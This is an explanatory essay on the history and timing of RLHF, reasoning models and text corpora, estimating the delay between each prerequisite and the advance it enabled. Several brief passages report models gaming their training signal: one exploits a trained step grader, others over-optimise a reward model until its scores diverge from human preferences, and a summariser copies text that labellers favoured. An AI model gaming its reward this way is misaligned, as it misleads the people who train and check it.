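| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data law for language, December 2017 | Billion Word collection | December 2013 | 4 years |
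| Kaplan laws, January 2020 | Transformer | June 2017 | 2 years 7 months |
| Correction, March 2022 | The rule it corrected | January 2020 | 2 years 2 months |

The equal-growth rule does not depend on the Kaplan laws, so it could have been found first. A group that ran the fixed-budget test in 2019 would have had no error to correct. DeepMind must have spent some of the 26 months on its 400 training runs, but none of the delay came from waiting for a new chip or dataset.

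## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, from early preference learning to ChatGPT

Scaling laws predict how well a language model will guess the next word, but good guesses don't always help the person asking. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Asked in French for a short story about a frog travelling in time to ancient Greece, OpenAI's GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, which is a plausible way for a web page to continue. InstructGPT, a model of the same size that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, began telling the frog's story. Ten months after announcing InstructGPT, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in nearly the same way.

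### Learning from rewards and comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions and at some point receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and training raises the probability of actions that lead to more reward than expected. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Nobody has a formula for measuring how good a summary is or how graceful a backflip is, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better.

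In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a way to turn such comparisons into scores. If A has the score r_A and B has the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Chess ratings use the same idea to estimate who will win a game.

In TAMER (2008), Bradley Knox and Peter Stone let people train an agent by showing approval or disapproval, which the agent learned to predict. By 2012 Riad Akrour and colleagues were learning rewards from people's rankings of an agent's attempts, and Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues had described a general framework for reinforcement learning from preferences. But the tasks were small. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that Akrour's continuous tasks had four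 degrees of freedom and that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Aaron Wilson and colleagues asked for comparisons of short clips in 2012, but a program answered in place of people.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In June 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, kept this basic approach but used deep networks for both the policy and the reward. While the agent practised maximising the predicted reward, people compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, each lasting one or two seconds, and the reward network adjusted its scores to fit their choices.

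Their best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat. Training it took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time. On standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons gave nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent learned a good deal in most games but never got past the first level of Qbert.

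The method was practical because people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's experience. An Atari run needed about $25 of computing and five hours of labelling, worth $36 at the US minimum wage. But people had to keep making comparisons throughout training. When the group collected them only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced very long rallies.

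The 2012 work already contained the central idea but lacked deep reinforcement learning. In December 2013, DeepMind published a network that learned Atari games from screen pixels. More stable ways to train policies followed in 2015 and 2016, and Christiano and colleagues used two of them. They describe scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning as their main contribution.

### PPO

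A policy can get much worse if training changes it too much after a few lucky or unlucky attempts. In July 2017 John Schulman and four colleagues at OpenAI published proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the incentive for large changes. Let q be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be its advantage, which measures how much better the result was than expected. Training maximises the average of

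min[q·A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A]

where "clip" keeps q within the given range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action has an advantage of 2. Raising q from 1 to 1.2 increases the objective from 2 to 2.4, but raising it further gains nothing. If the advantage is −2 and q has risen to 1.5, the minimum is −3 rather than −2.4, so making a bad action more likely still carries the full cost. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) therefore calls the objective a pessimistic bound.

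PPO became OpenAI's standard algorithm for RLHF, but it was a soft prerequisite because Christiano and colleagues had trained their agents without it.

### How RLHF trains a language model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied PPO to a pretrained language model. The language model is the policy, each token is an action, and the model receives a reward when the answer is complete. Later projects usually began by training the model on answers written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

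The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, and a labeller picks the best or ranks them. These choices train a reward model, which is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the labeller would make that choice.

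| Score of preferred answer | Score of rejected answer | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2 | 27% | 1.31 |

In the last row, the reward model ranks the answers in the wrong order, and the gradient on the two scores is nearly three times as large as in the first row. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

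Finally, PPO trains the language model to get high scores. The reward model has seen only a limited range of answers and can give high scores to nonsense, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the two models are. Natasha Jaques and colleagues had already used a similar penalty in generating music.

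Suppose β is 0.2 and the reward model overrates an oddly worded answer:

| Answer | Score | Probability relative to starting model | Penalty | Penalised reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible | 2.0 | 2 times | 0.14 | 1.86 |
| Oddly worded | 3.0 | 1,000 times | 1.38 | 1.62 |

The sensible answer ranks higher once the penalty is applied, despite its lower score. One of Ziegler's models, trained without any penalty, produced text such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

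Ziegler and colleagues also give the best possible policy under this objective:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β at 0.2, an answer that scores one point higher than another becomes about 148 times as likely, relative to that other answer, as it was under the starting model. But an answer the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero. RLHF of this kind can only select among things the model can already do, so it needed capable language models first.

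### What went wrong with the first summaries

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, and in September Ziegler and colleagues published their results from training a 774-million-parameter version on human preferences. After 5,000 human choices, each among four continuations of a passage from a novel, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

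Summarization was less successful because the model learned to copy its source text. With 60,000 labels, its summaries beat human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But on news articles it copied whole sentences 98% of the time, and labellers slightly preferred a program that simply copied the first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copied text because this was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Copying did keep most summaries truthful. Of 30 Reddit summaries, 26 made only claims that the post supported, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries.

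The labels were poor. When choosing among four options, two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a hired labeller agreed only about 40% of the time. Chance would give 25%. The system also retrained the reward model continuously, so it could already be using a careless labeller's data by the time anyone identified the labeller.

In a more alarming failure, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model sought the lowest ratings while still writing fluent English. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

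A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fixed much of this by managing the labelling better. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking their work. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. This figure is not directly comparable with Ziegler's because the labellers were choosing between two summaries.

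The group released 64,832 comparisons and trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on human-written summaries. Longer summaries had an advantage, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

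Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when the penalty is too weak. Optimising against the reward model improved the summaries at first and then made them worse, until the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. Good results also required about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for the larger model and thousands of hours of labour for the comparisons.

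This step was delayed because the researchers had to learn how to get reliable judgements, not because labellers were scarce. Paid labellers had been available since before ImageNet. The researchers discovered the problem by running an experiment with 60,000 labels. They might have found the remedy sooner by thinking faster, but it would have been hard to predict how labellers would behave without employing some.

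### InstructGPT

OpenAI wanted a model that followed instructions of every kind, not just requests for summaries. That required a large collection of realistic instructions, which did not exist. Customers seldom typed plain instructions into GPT-3 because it didn't follow them reliably. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked labellers to write the first prompts, trained an early model on demonstrations, and collected the prompts that people sent to it. The final training set thus depended on the release of the early model, which OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) dates to January 2021.

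About 40 contractors did the labelling. The data consisted of roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 with rankings, and 31,000 unlabelled prompts for reinforcement learning. Labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time. This was much faster than comparing pairs separately, because ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs.

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks where answers should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

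The small model's result shows how badly GPT-3 suited its users, not that the small model contained more knowledge. Its training also relied on a larger model, because Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for every size of InstructGPT. InstructGPT still made silly mistakes, such as offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

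The final stage, reinforcement learning, took 60 petaflop-days for the largest model, less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI argued that so little training mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, which fits the formula for the best possible policy.

### Whether preference training was necessary

Supervised training can also teach a model to follow instructions. Two projects from 2021, FLAN and T0, used existing language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on each project's data and compared the results with their own supervised model, which had learned from the labellers' demonstrations. Against this model, the FLAN version won about 30% of comparisons and the T0 version 27%, while InstructGPT won 73%.

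FLAN and T0 did poorly mostly because of the examples they were trained on. Their datasets consist largely of tasks whose answers a program can check, such as classification, but about 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. All three losing models learned by supervised training, and the one trained on realistic demonstrations did best.

InstructGPT's 73% is better evidence for preference training, because InstructGPT started from a supervised model trained on the same demonstrations. But it also had 33,000 ranked prompts. A fair test would have put the labour spent on ranking into writing more demonstrations for the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to run that comparison for summaries but could not afford it.

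OpenAI's products suggest that supervised training was good enough to sell. The InstructGPT models that became the default for its customers in January 2022 used what the company called a slightly different training method. OpenAI later disclosed that it had trained them without a reward model, on demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had given top marks. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* says that the next model, davinci-002, was supervised in the same way and that davinci-003, released in late November 2022, was trained with PPO. Customers had therefore been using supervised models for most of 2022.

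Preference training seems to have been helpful but not strictly necessary for making a useful assistant. It improved answers for a modest amount of compute, but a chatbot trained only on good demonstrations could probably have shown the public much of what ChatGPT showed them.

### The ten months before ChatGPT

OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022 and released ChatGPT on 30 November. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT but had collected the data slightly differently. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies from the chatbot. The company mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data and ran several rounds of training. The base model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022.

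None of this needed a scientific advance. Collecting conversations and retraining the model took some of the ten months, though the public accounts don't give a figure. According to The Verge (2024), Schulman did not decide on the release until two weeks before the end of November, when much of the system already existed. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and finished the rest in a sprint.

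OpenAI had some evidence of demand for the chatbot by then, though the team only later saw it as a sign of lasting appeal. Liam Fedus, who worked on the chatbot, recalls that about 10% of its small group of testers used it every day. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

The new base model made ChatGPT better, but GPT-3 could probably have supported a recognisable version. OpenAI had been offering an instruction-following model, trained by supervised learning on demonstrations, since January 2021, and it could have used conversations as demonstrations too. The company could have tried a free chatbot that year, although it would have made more mistakes and might not have become as popular.

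### The ready date

The last hard prerequisite for using RLHF to make general assistants was a language model that could attempt a wide range of tasks. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, was that model, and InstructGPT followed 20 months later.

The success of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT makes this date less certain, because the largest GPT-2 was slightly bigger. But the small InstructGPT had trained on far more text, and its reward model was four times the size of the largest GPT-2. Only 8 of 30 summaries from Ziegler's supervised model were accurate, which also suggests that GPT-2 had too little ability for human feedback to bring out. If GPT-2 would have been enough, the residual delay grows to nearly three years.

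| Advance | Last hard prerequisite | Ready date | Residual delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complex behaviour from comparisons, June 2017 | Deep reinforcement learning | December 2013 | 3 years 6 months |
| RLHF for a language model, September 2019 | GPT-2 | February 2019 | 7 months |
| InstructGPT, January 2022 | GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1 year 8 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | GPT-3 | May 2020 | 2 years 6 months |

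Of the delays in this chain, the three and a half years before the backflip are the most likely to have been caused by a missing idea, or at least by a shortage of people interested in trying it. Deep networks and methods for learning from preferences already existed, but hardly anyone combined them. Paul Christiano co-wrote all four of the OpenAI papers from 2017 to 2022, which present the work partly as research on aligning AI systems with what people want. A wider group with commercial motives might have started sooner.

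InstructGPT came out 20 months after GPT-3. Several of the steps between them had to happen in order, and people did much of the work by hand. The summarisation results appeared four months after GPT-3, and the early instruction-following model came out four months after that. The final year included gathering prompts from that model's users, ranking answers and training on them.

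## Reasoning models and their dependence on capable base models

RLHF relies on people to judge answers, which is slow and expensive. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often judge them instead, by checking the final answer or running tests on the code. Developers make a reasoning model by training a language model on such problems until it learns to write out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024. It solved 79.2% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, compared with 9.3% for the company's GPT-4o. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company trained it.

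### From scratchpads to process feedback

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that must answer immediately has little room for a calculation with many steps. Writing the steps down gives it more computation and lets later tokens draw on earlier results. In November 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to do this and called the written steps a scratchpad.

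A month earlier, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had published GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. They also trained one model to write solutions and a second, called a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. The first model wrote many solutions to each problem, and they submitted the one the verifier scored highest.

In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a few worked examples in the prompt could get a large model to write out its reasoning without extra training. This technique, chain-of-thought prompting, improved results on arithmetic and commonsense questions, but small models gained little from it.

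Two months later, Eric Zelikman and colleagues turned such working into training data with a method called STaR. The model attempts problems with known answers, a program keeps the working that led to correct answers, and the model trains on it before trying again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the core of later reasoning training to these early projects, which generated several attempts, judged them by an outside signal, and made the successful ones more likely. But Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) note in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* that older reinforcement-learning methods stopped improving after a few rounds and made little good use of longer working.

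One possible problem was feedback based only on the final answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so a program that checks only the answer would reward the mistake. In November 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared this outcome feedback with process feedback, which grades every step. On grade-school math problems, the two led to similar numbers of correct answers, but process feedback led to fewer errors in the working. In May 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder, competition-style problems and found that a verifier trained on people's grades for each step was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on outcomes.

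DeepSeek tried process feedback, which had seemed promising, but abandoned it. Guo and colleagues found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was right. The model also learned to exploit the trained grader. They trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with rewards only for correct final answers and proper formatting. R1 was also rewarded for keeping to one language and for being helpful and safe, but not for getting individual steps right, so neither model depended on process feedback. OpenAI has said much less about o1, but the model's credits page lists 21 foundational contributors, including Cobbe, Wei and Lightman, who had previously worked on verifiers, chain-of-thought prompting and process feedback, respectively.

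### How training on checkable answers works

PPO usually estimates the expected reward with a second network, the value model, which is often about as large as the language model and uses a lot of memory. In February 2024 DeepSeek published group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and compares each answer with other answers to the same question.

The model first writes several solutions to one problem. A program then compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For a programming problem, it runs the code on a set of tests. Next comes the advantage of each answer:

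A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, with PPO's limit on large changes and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. With four sampled answers, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
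| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

When only one of the four answers to a problem is right, training strongly reinforces it. When all four are wrong, none is above average, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. The same happens when all four are right.

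Guo and colleagues first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, without showing it any human solutions. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The limit on answer length was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterward. Both accuracy and answer length jumped when the limit changed.

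R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to the version of the paper published in Nature in 2025. The January preprint gave the final figure as 71.0%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses can't explain much of the gain. The model's working grew longer throughout training, and it increasingly rechecked its steps or tried another approach, although the reward didn't depend on either behavior.

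Repeated short attempts are a poor substitute for extended reasoning. When Guo and colleagues took the most common of 64 GPT-4o answers to each problem, the model's AIME score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Each attempt started afresh, so the model could not correct mistakes from earlier ones.

R1-Zero was awkward to use because its reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples, then added further rounds of supervised training and reinforcement learning, with some rewards based on preferences. These steps hardly changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8%, but they made R1 much better at following instructions. Other developers soon used similar methods.

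### Testing the threshold

GRPO can favour correct answers only if a group contains at least one. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of including a correct one. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 1.6%, and nearly all the computation is wasted. A weak base model therefore learns slowly or not at all from hard problems.

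Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, made a broader version of this argument in a June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He compared a weak model to a pigeon, which would not get better at chess by thinking for a thousand years. He said of trying the method on GPT-2, "I don't think it would have gotten you almost anything". But he also thought that reasoning models could have come earlier, and admitted that he had not measured how capable a base model had to be. The podcast's hosts went further and suggested, as an untested hypothesis, that OpenAI needed GPT-4 and GPT-4o first.

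DeepSeek's early failures seem to support a threshold based on size. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, while models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters improved. Yet Guo and colleagues also report a success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Alibaba released the model in August 2024, a month before o1, so it could not have learned long reasoning from o1's answers.

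Seven billion parameters were therefore enough for a real gain, though a much smaller one than R1-Zero's. The earlier 7-billion-parameter model may have failed because it had seen less mathematics, or because DeepSeek was still working out how to run the training. Small models can also use long reasoning that they would struggle to discover themselves. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's written reasoning scored 28.9% on the same contest, three times GPT-4o's score.

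Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models with 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. Both models started with similarly low scores. After the same 250 steps of PPO, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

The researchers traced the gap to habits the models had before reinforcement learning. Qwen already checked its results and dropped failing approaches fairly often, while Llama rarely did either. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters seldom backtracked. When they trained the small Llama on worked examples that included backtracking, written by another AI model, and repeated the reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked equally well if they showed the right habits,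 while equally long examples filled with placeholder text left Llama's accuracy at 30–35%.

In a further test, Llama also matched Qwen after more pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for these habits. So a developer who knew what to look for could easily add what Llama lacked, at least in this game. Countdown is a narrow test, though, since it requires a lot of searching and hardly any mathematical knowledge.

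In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues started reinforcement learning at different points in a base model's pretraining to find how early it could work. Their model had one billion parameters, fewer than the largest GPT-2. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning with GRPO raised its accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Pretraining to that point takes roughly 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about as much as training the large translation transformer of 2017. Results this early were fragile, and with some random seeds the model did not improve at all. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone did as well as supervised training followed by reinforcement learning.

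The gains were smaller on harder, competition-style problems. A base model four times the size started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the small model did. Adding 10 billion math-rich tokens to the small model's pretraining helped much more.

Brown's example still looks right, but that result suggests the reason is GPT-2's training text rather than its size. GPT-2 learned from general web pages, not a collection chosen to include much mathematics, and would probably have gained little. A model of its size can gain something if it is trained on the right text. Bansal and colleagues used a carefully chosen modern collection, a fifth of it high-quality mathematics, so their experiment doesn't show that a developer could have done the same with the text available in 2019. DeepSeek also used text from its own time. The pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3-Base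 contained a good deal of step-by-step reasoning, including some answers from OpenAI's models that people had posted on the web.

### New abilities or better selection

If reinforcement learning only selects among solutions that a base model can already produce, then the base model sets a ceiling as well as a threshold. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is how current methods work. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. An invented pair of problems shows how it can reverse a ranking:

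| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on A, but it has lost B altogether.

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, the group read the working for the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25.

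Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing 20 trained models with the models they started from. Where the starting model often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from how often the trained model finished within the token limit. Where the starting model already finished, the gain came from being right more often. Problems that only the trained model could solve, minus those that only the starting model could solve, added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that seemed to be new successes and confirmed only 3.5% of them. However, all 20 starting models were already reasoning models, so the results are better evidence about later rounds of training than about the step from a base model to R1-Zero.

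Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a base model can solve. Bansal and colleagues found that applying it directly to a base model raised pass@32 as well as pass@1. They saw the narrowing that Yue and colleagues describe only when supervised training came first. The two results may be compatible, because in some of Yue's comparisons the base model overtakes the trained one only after 32 attempts, and because Bansal's lightly trained model had more left to learn. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) also cites ProRL, whose developers argue that much longer training lets a model solve problems that its base model could not solve even with many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@256 for several model families, but in its method a teacher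 helps the model with problems at the edge of its ability, so the new solutions don't come from reinforcement learning alone.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), training improves small steps that a model can already manage, which lets it reach long solutions that it could not reach before. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete all twenty about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model will solve the whole problem 12% of the time.

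On either view, the base model has to come first. Selecting whole solutions requires a base model that sometimes produces them, and building long solutions from short ones requires a base model that can produce the short ones. RLHF is limited by its base model in the same way.

### People and processors at OpenAI

OpenAI was researching reasoning well before it had a method that worked. Brown recalls telling Ilya Sutskever over a meal in late 2021 that a general way for language models to reason was a long way off. Sutskever thought it might not be that hard, and was already exploring reinforcement learning with others at the company. Brown, who joined OpenAI later, says that this early work did not produce a reasoning model but that later work built on it.

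Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022. According to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, he worked on high-school competition problems while colleagues launched ChatGPT. His team, MathGen, was trying to improve the models' poor mathematical ability. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he says that they built several special-purpose systems, but a model trained with a more general method then beat all of them on the mathematics tests. When Lightman read the model's working, he saw it stop, identify a mistake and go back, which he had doubted a language model would ever do.

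The researchers had discussed at length how to get the model to backtrack. They eventually let it think for longer, at first only as a baseline, and it backtracked without any special design. Brown also says that much of the earlier research did not work out. He dates the first conclusive signs of success to October or November 2023.

Scaling up the method then led to an argument about processors, because OpenAI was smaller in 2023, had less computing power, and had to take resources away from other projects. Brown says the decision was difficult and controversial and made some people unhappy. Some colleagues doubted that the results were important or would carry over to other subjects. One left for a competitor before o1's release, still thinking that OpenAI was overrating the work, and changed their mind only when their new colleagues reacted to o1 with alarm. Neither interview gives the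 number of processors the project received.

Lightman says much of the remaining work was engineering, because nobody had run such algorithms at that scale on such new systems. Once the infrastructure existed, a small group could do a lot with it. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three researchers prepared an OpenAI model for the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, ending with a two-month sprint. They relied on systems that other teams had built.

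### The ready date

Most of the earlier results in this chain were useful but replaceable.

| Component | Published | Could a reasoning model have worked without it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | Yes, since textbooks and contests also supply problems with answers |
| Trained verifiers | October 2021 | Yes, because a program can compare final answers |
| Scratchpads and chain of thought | November 2021 and January 2022 | No, but written working is part of the idea itself |
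| STaR | March 2022 | Yes, though it showed that a model could learn from its own solutions |
| Process feedback | November 2022 and May 2023 | Yes, as R1-Zero did |
| GRPO | February 2024 | Yes, since Gandhi and colleagues used PPO |

That leaves the base model as the last hard prerequisite, and the date depends on how capable it had to be. GPT-3 could probably have improved somewhat on grade-school problems. But its limit of 2,048 tokens, including the prompt, left little room for long reasoning. It was also trained on much less mathematics than the models that later succeeded. Even a large and much newer model may hardly ever backtrack, as with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. An experiment with GPT-3 might have produced a modest improvement that few people noticed.

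A better early candidate is Minerva, a very large Google model described in June 2022. Like Qwen2-Math, it had been trained further on mathematical text, which mattered more than size in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. It might still have needed some examples of backtracking, but people could have written those. The cautious choice is GPT-4, released in March 2023, which was more capable overall and could handle much longer texts.

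| Base model that would have been enough | Ready date | Residual delay to o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 4 years 4 months |
| Minerva | June 2022 | 2 years 3 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 year 6 months |

A good enough base model most plausibly became available between June 2022 and March 2023, leaving a delay of one and a half to two and a quarter years before o1's release. Sutskever and others were already pursuing the idea in late 2021, so the lack of such a model delayed it by roughly six to fifteen months. Counting from GPT-4, OpenAI took seven or eight months to get conclusive results, and another ten or eleven to scale up the method and release o1.

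Some of the earlier delay came from a shift in research interests. Brown recalls that deep reinforcement learning was the leading topic from about 2015 to 2019, and that many researchers lost faith in it when GPT-3 succeeded without it. They were leaving the field just as base models were becoming good enough to benefit from reinforcement learning.

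## Text corpora and benchmarks as prerequisites

RLHF and reasoning models both required capable base models, which learn from very large collections of text. Most of that text was written long before anyone trained on it, but someone still had to gather it, discard the junk and remove duplicates. Researchers also needed benchmarks, shared tests with a common scoring rule, to tell whether the resulting models were better.

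### Parliaments and translation contests

Translation researchers got usable text early because parliaments were already translating their debates. The European Parliament publishes its debates in several languages, so a program only has to match up the sentences. Organisers of the yearly translation contests packaged these records with other sources. Bahdanau and colleagues list the 2014 English-French data as 61 million words from the European Parliament, 421 million from the United Nations, 5.5 million of news commentary and about 362 million from the web. They cut these 850 million words to 348 million with an automatic selection method.

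The supply of text paired with its translation is limited by how much people translate. A language model can learn from any text, so its developers have far more to choose from, but nobody has checked most of that text.

### From unpublished novels to the filtered web

OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018 on BookCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books that other researchers had assembled by 2015. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* explains that OpenAI wanted long stretches of unbroken text. The Billion Word collection of 2013 was about the same size, but its sentences had been shuffled, so a model could not learn from it how one sentence leads to the next. BookCorpus needed little cleaning beyond repairing garbled characters and standardising punctuation. Both collections were older than the transformer, so a shortage of text did not delay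 this first model.

For GPT-2, OpenAI wanted more varied text. Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, gives away copies of a large part of the web. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, found much of this text unintelligible, as Trinh and Le had in 2018. Paying people to sort it would have cost too much, so Radford's team collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three karma, the points that other users award. This gave 45 million links. After removing duplicates, Wikipedia articles and other unwanted pages, they had about 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text, which they called WebText.

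OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* calls this use of Reddit's votes the key innovation. It was also easy to copy. UCI's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021) describes how outsiders built their own version from public Reddit links. They discarded non-English pages, pages that shared too many five-word sequences with another page, and pages shorter than 128 tokens, which left 38 GB.

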